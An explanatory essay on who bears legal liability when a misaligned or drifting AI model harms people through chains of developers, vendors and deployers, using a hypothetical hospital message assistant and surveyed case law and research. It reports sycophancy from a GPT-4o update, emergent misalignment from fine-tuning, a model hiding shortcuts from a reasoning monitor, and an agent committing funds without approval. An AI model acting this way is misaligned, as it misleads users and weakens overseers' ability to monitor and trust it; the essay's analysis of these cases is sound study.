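# Who is liable when a misaligned AI model reaches people through layers of vendors

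## Who stands between a model and the person it harms?

Liability rules determine who must pay when an AI product injures someone. They are hardest to apply when no single company made the product. A bank or hospital seldom trains its own model. It buys software from a vendor, and the vendor runs that software on a third company's model. If the model behaves in a way none of them intended and injures someone, all three have some connection to the injury, and each can usually point to something one of the others did.

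Researchers call this arrangement an AI supply chain. The most recent attempt to map it is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). They started from 36 large model providers, ran automated searches for news articles, press releases and company blogs dating from November 2022 onward, and used over 13,000 documents to map a network of about 9,700 organizations. The count is rough, since excluding rarely mentioned names reduces it to about 4,500. The map also lacks some of the detail a liability lawyer would want, because public documents omit private deals and coverage is densest around the big model providers. It is likely to miss a contract between a small software vendor and a regional hospital, for example.

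### The layers of the chain

In the simplest version, three firms stand between the model and the person at the far end. The developer trains a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model that other firms build products on, and updates it from time to time. Developers often keep the model on computers that they own or rent and sell access through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends in text and gets an answer back. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, stressed what follows from this: the developer keeps control of the model even while customers run their own products on it. A brake manufacturer cannot reach into the cars on the road and alter last year's brakes. A developer can change the model underneath all of its customers overnight. (Some developers publish the model itself instead, and then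 a vendor can run its own copy and decide when to replace it.)

The intermediate vendor builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to deployers. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), connects the model to databases and adds filters. A chain may contain several such vendors. The deployer is the organization that uses the product on its customers, patients, applicants or staff. It decides which tasks to give the product and whether a person checks the output. The affected person is at the end of the chain and has no part in these decisions.

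*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes what each party knows about a model. Developers know their models' limitations and recorded failures but not how the models will be used. Vendors, often smaller and less technically capable than developers, adapt the model for the setting where the harm will occur. Deployers understand their own use best but may not know about a weakness found further up the chain. These labels vary between authors. Reed and colleagues call the vendor the "deployer", while in the EU's AI Act "deployer" means the organization that uses the system and "provider" means the developer.

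One company can also hold several positions. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI trains models, supplies them to other firms and runs its own chatbot. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, September 2026) collects the reactions of five health-system leaders to a new link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a widely used system for hospital records. Because the link connects the developer's own product to the hospital's record system, it is harder to tell the developer from the vendor.

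### A hospital and its message assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital lets patients write to their care team through an online portal. To cope with the volume, it buys a message assistant from a health-software vendor, which runs the assistant on a developer's foundation model. The vendor's instructions tell the model to answer routine questions and pass anything possibly urgent to a nurse. This works for a year. Then the developer updates the model, and the assistant now tends to reassure patients in cases it used to pass to the nurse. Nobody at the hospital notices the change. A patient recovering from surgery writes that one calf is sore and swollen. The assistant replies that soreness is common after an operation and suggests rest. The patient has a blood clot, arrives at the emergency department two days late, and suffers lasting injury.

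Most of the invented hospital's setup has a counterpart in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies, from 2023 to 2025, of AI-drafted replies to patients. The live pilots ran mainly inside Epic, often on OpenAI's GPT-4 with the institution's own customization. In those pilots, the AI only wrote drafts, and clinicians nearly always had to edit them before sending, a check the invented hospital has dropped.

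The assistant in this case is misaligned because it favors something other than what its makers and users intended, perhaps keeping patients calm at the expense of catching emergencies. Since the change came after the hospital had started using the assistant, it is also value drift, which is a change over time in what a deployed model favors or how it weighs competing aims, whether caused by an update or something else. If the assistant had quoted a wrong dose because of a typing error in the vendor's database, it would have been faulty but not misaligned. The distinction may hardly matter to the patient, but it matters a good deal to anyone asking which firm could have caught the problem, because a wrong database entry is in one place where somebody can find it, unlike a shift in how a model weighs reassurance against caution.

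### The legal vocabulary

A court looks at what people and companies did, knew and promised, since misalignment and drift are not legal categories. The patient in the example probably has no contract with the vendor or the developer, and so must rely mainly on tort law, which lets someone claim money for a wrongful injury even without a contract between the parties.

Negligence is the most common tort. The patient has to show that a firm owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the injury. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A firm is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm times the size *L* of the loss, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose that rerunning a set of test messages after each model update would cost the vendor $5,000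 and lower the chance of a $2 million injury by one percentage point. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $20,000, which is more than they cost, so skipping them is negligent.

The formula presupposes that someone could have foreseen the risk, and scholars disagree about when that is true of AI errors. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, reply in effect that the law requires foresight only of the kind of harm, not of exactly how it happens. On that view, a firm cannot use an AI agent's unpredictability as an excuse, because everyone knows that agents sometimes act unpredictably. The second position looks stronger in the hospital case. No one could have predicted the specific message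 about the calf, but a missed emergency is an obvious risk in a tool that sorts patients' messages.

Strict liability does away with the need to prove carelessness, although the victim must still prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm. Vicarious liability is something else: it makes one party answer for another's wrong without any fault of its own, as an employer answers for an employee. Somebody did wrong, and somebody else pays. Blycha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether whoever deploys an AI agent should be strictly liable for it, and they warn that such a rule would discourage use unless firms had practical means to manage and insure the exposure. (They are also proposing the technical system that would supply those means, so they have a stake in the warning.)

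Suppose a court values the patient's injury at $2 million and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the vendor and 20 percent to the hospital. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $2 million from any one of them. If the hospital pays, it has recourse, a right to recover some or all of the money from the others. Here it could seek $1 million from the developer and $600,000 from the vendor. This right may come from the general law, which calls it contribution, or from an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the loss. But the vendor may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay. The hospital may then have to bear the vendor's $600,000 as well as its own $400,000. Many US states have limited joint and several liability. Where each firm owes only its own share, the patient loses the $600,000 that the vendor can't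 pay.

### Three questions that a chain pulls apart

Whom the victim can sue, who finally bears the loss, and who then has a reason to prevent the next case are separate questions. When one company makes and sells a product, they usually have the same answer, and treating them as one question does little harm. In a chain of vendors, the answers can be entirely different. The patient sues the hospital, the only firm the patient has heard of, and the hospital's insurer pays. The hospital's contract caps what the vendor owes at a year's fees, and the vendor's contract with the developer excludes such claims. The patient has been compensated, but the developer has lost nothing and may never learn of the case, and the same model continues to answer messages at other hospitals.

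The first question is harder in a chain because the victim has to prove what went wrong and where. Computer ethicists have long written about the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible. Cobbe and colleagues argued that the problem has grown from many people within one organization to many organizations, each of which keeps control of its own component. Typically no single organization controls the whole chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon."

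When a language model passes through a chain of organizations, each can add its own instructions to the model and can see only the ones it wrote, according to *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) adds that the layers interact, so their combined effect is hard to predict or to trace to any one of them. In the hospital case, the vendor's instructions were harmless on the old model, and the updated model might be harmless under another vendor's instructions. The developer and the vendor could then each truthfully say that their own part had passed its tests.

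This agreement is less independent than it looks, because Singh wrote both the 2023 and the 2026 paper, with different colleagues, and Reed and colleagues build on the earlier one. All of them argue from how the technology and the contracts work, not from a count of cases in which victims failed to find the responsible firm. Their argument also leaves open that a court could attribute an injury to one company, as Cobbe and colleagues expressly acknowledge. Firms' ignorance of risks is also largely a result of choice. Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason why knowledge of risks stays within the firm that has it, and firms can agree by contract to share that knowledge.

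Much of the second question depends on bargaining power. A large developer depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the developer for its whole product. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers use this position to reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will and to disclaim legal responsibility for what happens through its use. The developer keeps control while the loss moves down the chain, which in medicine can mean as far as an individual doctor. The American Medical Association objected to that in the fall of 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms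 patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses. The association speaks for doctors and has an interest in the answer, but the academic work makes the same point about control.

A chain of vendors does the most harm to prevention, because the same firm must know about the fault, be able to fix it and have a reason to do so. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI can do harm, but nearly always said that dealing with it was the job of someone else in the chain. One engineer, who assembled translation demos from existing components, thought the next person along should handle bias in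 the output and said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. Widder and Nafus did not think the translation engineer was making excuses; he seemed to be stating what he believed was a fact. The sample is small, came partly through personal contacts and predates the chatbot boom. The interviews are good evidence of how engineers think about dividing responsibility, but they don't show how employers would act under a real threat of paying damages.

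*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which nobody intends harm. A company updates the software that turns doctors' dictation into text. The new version is better overall but mistranscribes a few medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patient records, and a second company's model, which uses those records to flag patients at risk of sepsis, becomes less accurate at some hospitals. Doctors respond more slowly to patients in danger, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. The dictation company may not know that it caused any of this. The sepsis company has every reason to fix the fault but may not know that the dictation company exists. Switching to another sepsis product may not help a hospital if the replacement uses the same records.

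Hopkins and colleagues separate four responses to such an event: stopping the harm (which they call "recourse", though lawyers use the word differently), repairing it, compensating for it and preventing the next one. A damages award compensates for the harm. Whether it also prevents the next one depends on which firm ends up paying and whether that firm could have noticed that anything had changed.

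## How does a vendor's model drift, and who can see it?

An AI product can start to behave differently while its name and interface stay the same. The developer may have updated the model, or the vendor may have retrained it or reworded its instructions. The product may have built up a memory of its users or gained new tools, or people may have begun to use it for something else. These changes all look alike to a deployer, if it notices them at all, but they differ in which firm caused them and which firm can undo them.

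### An update behind an unchanged name

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. This went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

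OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each new signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

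The update had also done well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name.

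This account is OpenAI's own, though it is frank about the mistakes. Because ChatGPT is OpenAI's product, the complaints and usage data came straight to the firm that could fix the problem, and it still took about three days to act. If the hospital's message assistant had changed in the same way, patients would have complained to the hospital, or not complained at all, since a reassuring answer is pleasant.

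Outside researchers have measured changes between model versions for several years. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Newer models change too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same API model name. The provider can point that name at a new version at any time. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests. A deployer that had approved a product after the first test would have been relying on a result that no longer held.

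Dated model names are meant to prevent this, since each refers to one fixed version, but they may not always do so. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that adapt to the scores of an AI evaluator, a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024. The measured strength of a link between the agents' preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same protocol and model name. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the test equipment could also produce eight exact zeros. Outsiders, including deployers, would have no way to tell which explanation is right.

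Developers can also change more than a model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change safety policies and the computer systems that run the model, and that they can do any of this without changing the address to which a customer's software sends its requests. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), this means that the model described in compliance paperwork may not be the one customers are getting.

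### What the vendor changes

Vendors can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually from their own field. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

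Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it in many other ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list experiments that trained models on incorrect advice, and others in which every training example was harmless, such as a statement of aesthetic taste. They also fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test items from the same field as the training data so that the training subject wouldn't affect the results. Models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single score is little help in predicting what a particular product will do. However, they trained each model only once on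 each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of the 13 datasets, and these controls showed almost none of the effect. That should reassure a careful vendor. But a less careful vendor that fine-tunes an assistant on old messages about appointments will naturally test it on appointments, while the damage may appear in what it says about symptoms. Adding a few extra questions may not be enough either, since Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven from one test question to the next. It is unclear how often this happens to real vendors, because most of the experiments used data that was bad throughout, and a vendor's data is more likely to be sound with some errors. Even a small amount of benign fine-tuning can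 cause a milder problem, making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to earlier work that Domingues and colleagues cite.

A vendor that kept the earlier model can easily undo a bad fine-tune, but repairing the fine-tuned model is harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that carries the broad misalignment. Blocking this pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. But blocking it requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor has only if it runs its own copy.

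A vendor can also change a model's behavior without training, by editing the system prompt. OpenAI's Sunday-night fix shows how quickly such an edit can work, and a bad edit can do harm just as quickly. Suppose several hospitals complain that the message assistant frightens patients, and the vendor adds a line telling it to avoid alarming language. The assistant's replies then favor reassurance over caution more than before, much as they did after the developer's update in the original case. This time the developer had no part in the change, and neither the developer nor the hospitals can read the line that caused it.

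### Memory, tools and new uses

The information a model receives can change while the model and its instructions stay fixed. Many products store facts from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model later. OpenAI found that in some cases this memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neumann and Singh give a hypothetical example involving connected data, in which an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The system looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the result as a crisis, and the model writes a crisis response. Ordinary stress has led to a formal report, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

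New tools have similar effects. If the hospital connects its assistant to the appointment calendar, the assistant may start offering appointments to patients it used to pass to a nurse. The hospital, as the deployer, caused this change, probably without thinking of the calendar connection as a change to the AI. Neumann and Singh expect such effects to become harder to follow as AI agents choose their own tools during a task, because the components may then differ between requests.

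Finally, people may use an unchanged product differently. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not seen much of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. The model itself has not drifted in such a case, but it may always have been misaligned for the new use and done no harm until someone tried it. A hospital could bring this about by closing its telephone advice line, so that sicker patients start to write in, and no other firm in the chain would know the line had closed.

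The table shows which firms can see a change in the model under the usual arrangement, in which the developer hosts it. Contracts can let other firms see changes too.

| What changes | Who can change it | Who can see the change | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | Developer | Developer; others only by testing the answers | Developer; the vendor too, if an older version is still on offer |
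| Fine-tuning | Vendor | Vendor; the developer too, if it hosts the training | Vendor |
| System prompt and filters | Vendor, and the developer for its own | Whichever firm wrote them | The same firm |
| Memory, records and tools | Vendor, deployer and users | Vendor, if it keeps full logs; deployer in part | Vendor or deployer, by clearing the memory or disconnecting the tool |
| The way people use the product | Deployer and users | Deployer | Deployer |

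The deployer can also switch the product off, whatever the cause, but it then loses the useful functions too, which would disrupt a hospital that has come to depend on them.

Going back to an old version is usually safer than trying to train the fault away. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. So although a little bad training can change a model's behavior widely, as in the fine-tuning experiments, corrective training may work only in the contexts it covers. A developer that retrains its model after one hospital's complaint may therefore fix the fault in the messages it was shown but not in similar ones, so the deployer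 has to check the repair on its own messages.

### What each kind of check can catch

Version pinning means requesting a specific dated version of the model and staying on it. This prevents drift caused by the developer's updates, but it doesn't detect drift. A pinned model can still behave differently with a new system prompt, a new tool or a new group of patients. Pinning also works only as long as the developer keeps serving that version. It can do harm too, because a customer pinned to a faulty version keeps the fault after customers who accept updates have received the correction.

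A regression test runs a saved set of inputs through the old and new versions and compares the results. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, offers a simple measure for this:

*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the kinds of outcome the old and new versions choose for it (such as answering it or passing it to a person), and *D* is the share of requests for which the two outcomes differ. Suppose the hospital's vendor has saved 500 patient messages. The old version passed 60 of them to a nurse. The new version answers 15 of those 60 itself and treats the other 485 messages as before. Then *D* is 15/500, or 3 percent.

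A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so the 3 percent has to be compared with the model's normal variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave different answers to the same question 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) examined this variation more closely by running each prompt 20 or 30 times on two models that nobody was updating. The vendor's 3 percent could be noise based on its size, but its direction suggests that it isn't. All 15 messages moved away from the nurse, which a vendor looking only at the total would miss. Random variation should move messages toward the nurse about as often as away, so the chance that all 15 would move away is one in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

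*RADE* acknowledges that *D* cannot detect a change in what an answer says if the kind of outcome stays the same. If the new version still passed the message about the swollen calf to a nurse, but with a summary calling it routine soreness, *D* would not change. Someone has to score the content as well, and there is no reliable shortcut for choosing which answers to score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for one in upgrades of the Qwen and Llama models, using programming problems among its tests, and found no universal signal of which answers would get worse. Saved messages also become outdated, so *RADE* recommends adding new ones that reflect how use has changed.

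*Test Before You Deploy* would use such tests to block an update until it meets set standards. This works well when the vendor can stay on the old version in the meantime. If the developer replaces the model in place, the tests can only detect problems after the new model is already in use. Still, a deployer has less to test than the developer. OpenAI had to anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of people might ask, whereas a hospital mainly needs to know whether its assistant still recognizes an emergency.

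Log review means reading what the product told people. It can reveal a change from any of the causes in the table, including new uses that no saved test covers, but reading only a sample of replies can miss rare errors. Suppose the assistant answers 2,000 messages a week, and one of those answers wrongly reassures a patient. A nurse who reads 200 random replies each week will come across such an answer about once every ten weeks, by which time about ten patients will have received one. The nurse must also recognize the error, and may not, because a wrongly reassuring reply usually reads well.

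Firms can automate some of this reading with a second AI model. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an automated monitor can search that text for signs of trouble. This is useful, but a clean record of reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of them in the finished work rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A firm that counted warnings in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The run was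 small and was not part of any released model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

The trend is also unfavorable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are doing so faster than it had expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about where larger and more capable models are heading, although it relied on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at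 solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. (That is what Lindsey's team works on, so it has an interest in the argument, but the institute does not share it.)

A hospital can still read every reply its assistant sends, whatever happens to the written reasoning, but it may lose the ability to find out why the assistant gave those replies. If inspecting a model's internal activity becomes the main way to learn why it did something, the developer, or a vendor running its own copy of a published model, will be able to do that, but few others will.

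Incident reports come last because somebody has usually been hurt, or nearly hurt, by the time anyone writes one. They can catch what every earlier check missed, as user feedback helped to do in the GPT-4o case. A single report of a late diagnosis rarely proves much. If nine hospitals report the same error in the month after an update, the errors look like a fault in the model, but only a firm that receives all nine reports can see the pattern. The vendor or the developer is best placed to collect reports, and the developer is best placed to investigate them. Lindsey describes a growing need for such forensic work at Anthropic and notes that it often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A hospital's report usually has to reach the developer through a vendor, whose own product it may make look bad.

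## Does a company answer for its AI as for an employee?

If a nurse had told the patient with the swollen calf to rest, the hospital would almost certainly have to pay for the mistake, even if it had hired, trained and supervised the nurse carefully. An employer answers for its employees' careless work under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), the main form of vicarious liability. The message assistant was doing work that nurses used to do, which is an argument for holding the hospital liable for the assistant's mistakes in the same way.

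The question matters most when nobody can show that the hospital itself was careless. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (Gredka-Ligarska, 2025) focuses on such a case, where an AI system doing human work injures an outsider even though the system has no defect. The victim may then get nothing through negligence or product liability, but could be compensated through vicarious liability.

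Several scholars think a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee. Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) would treat an algorithm as a company's employee for liability purposes if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. Anat Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) uses the same analogy to argue for strict liability. Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) develops the idea in the most detail, mainly for physical machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. All three scholars worry that a company could otherwise escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

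### The rule for human employees

A court first asks whether the person who caused the harm was an employee. The usual American test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by the private American Law Institute, whose restatements courts often follow. Under this test, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. A hospital can tell a nurse how to word a reply and when to call a doctor, but it tells a roofing firm only which roof to mend. The roofer is therefore an independent contractor, and a client is generally not liable for a contractor's carelessness (the next section covers the exceptions). Courts also consider who supplies the equipment, who takes the financial risk and who stands to profit.

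The employee must also have committed a tort. The employer is liable in addition to the employee, so the patient could sue the nurse as well. In principle, the employer can recover from the employee what it paid.

Finally, the employee must have been acting within the scope of employment. In 1834 an English judge said that a master was not liable for a cart driver who had gone "on a frolic of his own," and the law adopted his phrase for conduct outside that scope. A small deviation, such as a delivery driver stopping for lunch, is a detour, and the employer is still liable. Under the Restatement, employees are outside the scope of employment when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

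Some courts use a broader test based on the risks the business creates. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of the drydock where it lay, and the ship fell against the drydock and damaged it. The sailor had no reason to do this and was not serving the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because drunken sailors crossing a drydock are a normal risk of running ships. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), where an employee of a children's home had sexually abused children in its care. The home had forbidden such conduct, but it had given the employee the position that made the abuse possible.

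### Can a program be an employee?

Under the Restatement, only a person can be an agent, and "person" includes organizations but not software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this view, the message assistant is like the hospital's telephone. A company can be liable for how it uses a telephone, but not because the telephone has done anything wrong.

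The comment is less final than it sounds, because it begins with "at present" and, as Kolt points out, cites a single article in support and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side. Some scholars think agency law suits AI well because it already assumes that agents use their discretion and sometimes disobey. Others reply that a program can't be an agent because it can't agree to act for someone or owe that person duties.

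Huberman tries to get around this by proposing a new category, the "pure legal agent," which could make its deployer liable without having any rights, duties or property of its own. Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty because they have interests that might conflict with their principals'. Huberman argues that a machine has no such interests, so the duty would be redundant. This argument is more convincing for a machine that merely makes mistakes than for a misaligned model, whose aims can produce the conflict that the duty is supposed to prevent, whether or not we call those aims interests.

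Even if software could be an employee, it might fail the control test. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that someone who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the means resembles the client of an independent contractor, and so should not automatically answer for harmful means the agent chose. The more freedom a company gives its AI, the less the company resembles an employer. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs.

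The Restatement's wording partly answers Oliver, since a *right* to control is enough. A hospital that has the right to supervise its assistant but never does would still meet the test. But much of the right to control may belong to the developer and the vendor, in which case the hospital can truthfully say that it had no right to alter the model or its instructions.

Australian law leaves little room for treating an AI as an employee. In *Bird v DP* (2024), a man known as DP sued a Catholic diocese over a priest who had abused him in 1971, when DP was five. The priest was not an employee, but the lower courts held the diocese vicariously liable because the relationship was close enough to employment. The High Court reversed that decision and limited vicarious liability to employment, declining to follow English courts in extending it to relationships "akin to employment." A rule that excludes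 a priest working for his bishop can hardly cover a computer program, so Australia would probably need legislation to make companies vicariously liable for their AI.

### Can a program commit a tort?

Vicarious liability requires an underlying wrong, and it isn't obvious what it means for software to be careless. Huberman would judge a machine only by its outward behavior, without inspecting the algorithm. Under this test, a self-driving car that runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign. Negligence law already judges people in the same way, by what they do rather than what they were thinking. The test also keeps the deployer from paying for every accident, since even a careful driver would have had some of them.

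This would greatly help victims at the end of a long chain. The patient would compare the assistant's reply with what a reasonable nurse would have written, and that comparison is much the same whether the fault came from the developer's update, the vendor's instructions or the hospital's records.

The human standard fits poorly when an AI makes different mistakes from people. Suppose that nurses overlook 10 of every 1,000 urgent messages and the assistant overlooks only 6, but one of the 6 is a message about a swollen calf that any nurse would have caught. The hospital has made its patients safer on average, but it would still be liable for that reply under Huberman's test, which applies to the particular act. This seems right because a nurse with an excellent record is also liable for a careless mistake, and the hospital still benefits from the lower error rate by paying for fewer mistakes.

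The choice of standard could also influence what companies build. Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, and Kolt considers the effects of applying the same rule to AI. A medical AI assistant would have to meet a higher standard than a general chatbot answering the same question. Large developers might then avoid specialized products and leave them to smaller firms, such as the vendor in the hospital's chain, which have less money to spend on safety.

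### Is drift a frolic?

In 2000, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer, outside science fiction, "will not embark on a frolic of its own." Kolt, who quotes the remark, notes that it came decades before today's AI agents. Whether an AI can do so is now a serious question, because a deployer could argue that a drifting model has stopped doing the job it was given.

Yao accepts a version of this argument. When an AI system replaces its task with an aim nobody approved, Yao calls it a "computational frolic." In Yao's account, the user's vicarious liability then ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could depart from its task without checking back. Yao gives the example of a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to self-harm. The example draws on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

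On this account, an unauthorized act is not necessarily a frolic. Yao also discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had never approved this, but it was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao does not classify it as a frolic. To decide whether an act was a frolic, a court would read the interaction log and look for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the original goal.

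Yao's "autonomous drift" happens within a single interaction, whereas value drift may come from an update and affect thousands of separate conversations. The test's result is uncertain in the hospital case. The hospital's log would show a patient's question followed by a reply, which looks like the assigned task done badly. But if the updated model now prioritizes keeping patients calm over catching emergencies, a lawyer could call that a new aim. The log may not show whether the model had a new aim, particularly as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

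Huberman proposes a better answer, defining the scope of deployment by the task and its characteristic risks. A self-driving car's deployer would be liable for driving errors, even bizarre ones. The deployer might not be liable if the car, while experimenting with energy efficiency, ran its engine in a closed garage and killed someone with carbon monoxide. A missed emergency is the most characteristic risk of a tool that sorts patients' messages, so the hospital would remain liable regardless of whether the model was misaligned.

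The traditional purpose test probably leads to the same result. A human employee on a frolic is pursuing a private purpose, such as visiting a friend, whereas the drifted assistant is still answering the hospital's patients through the hospital's portal during working hours. Treating drift as a frolic would also have a bad practical effect, because a deployer would owe less the further its model departed from its instructions. Yao would make the developer liable instead, which leaves the patient someone to sue, but the patient would then have to win a product liability case against a distant company.

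### Which firm is the employer?

So far the hospital has been the employer in this analogy, but the vendor and the developer also shape what the assistant does. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are "shadow principals." A principal is the person an agent acts for. The user appears to be the only principal, but the developer has a persistent and extensive influence on the agent that is hard to see and never complete. Lee argues that agency law can't yet deal adequately with such a party, and proposes adapting the law rather than abandoning it.

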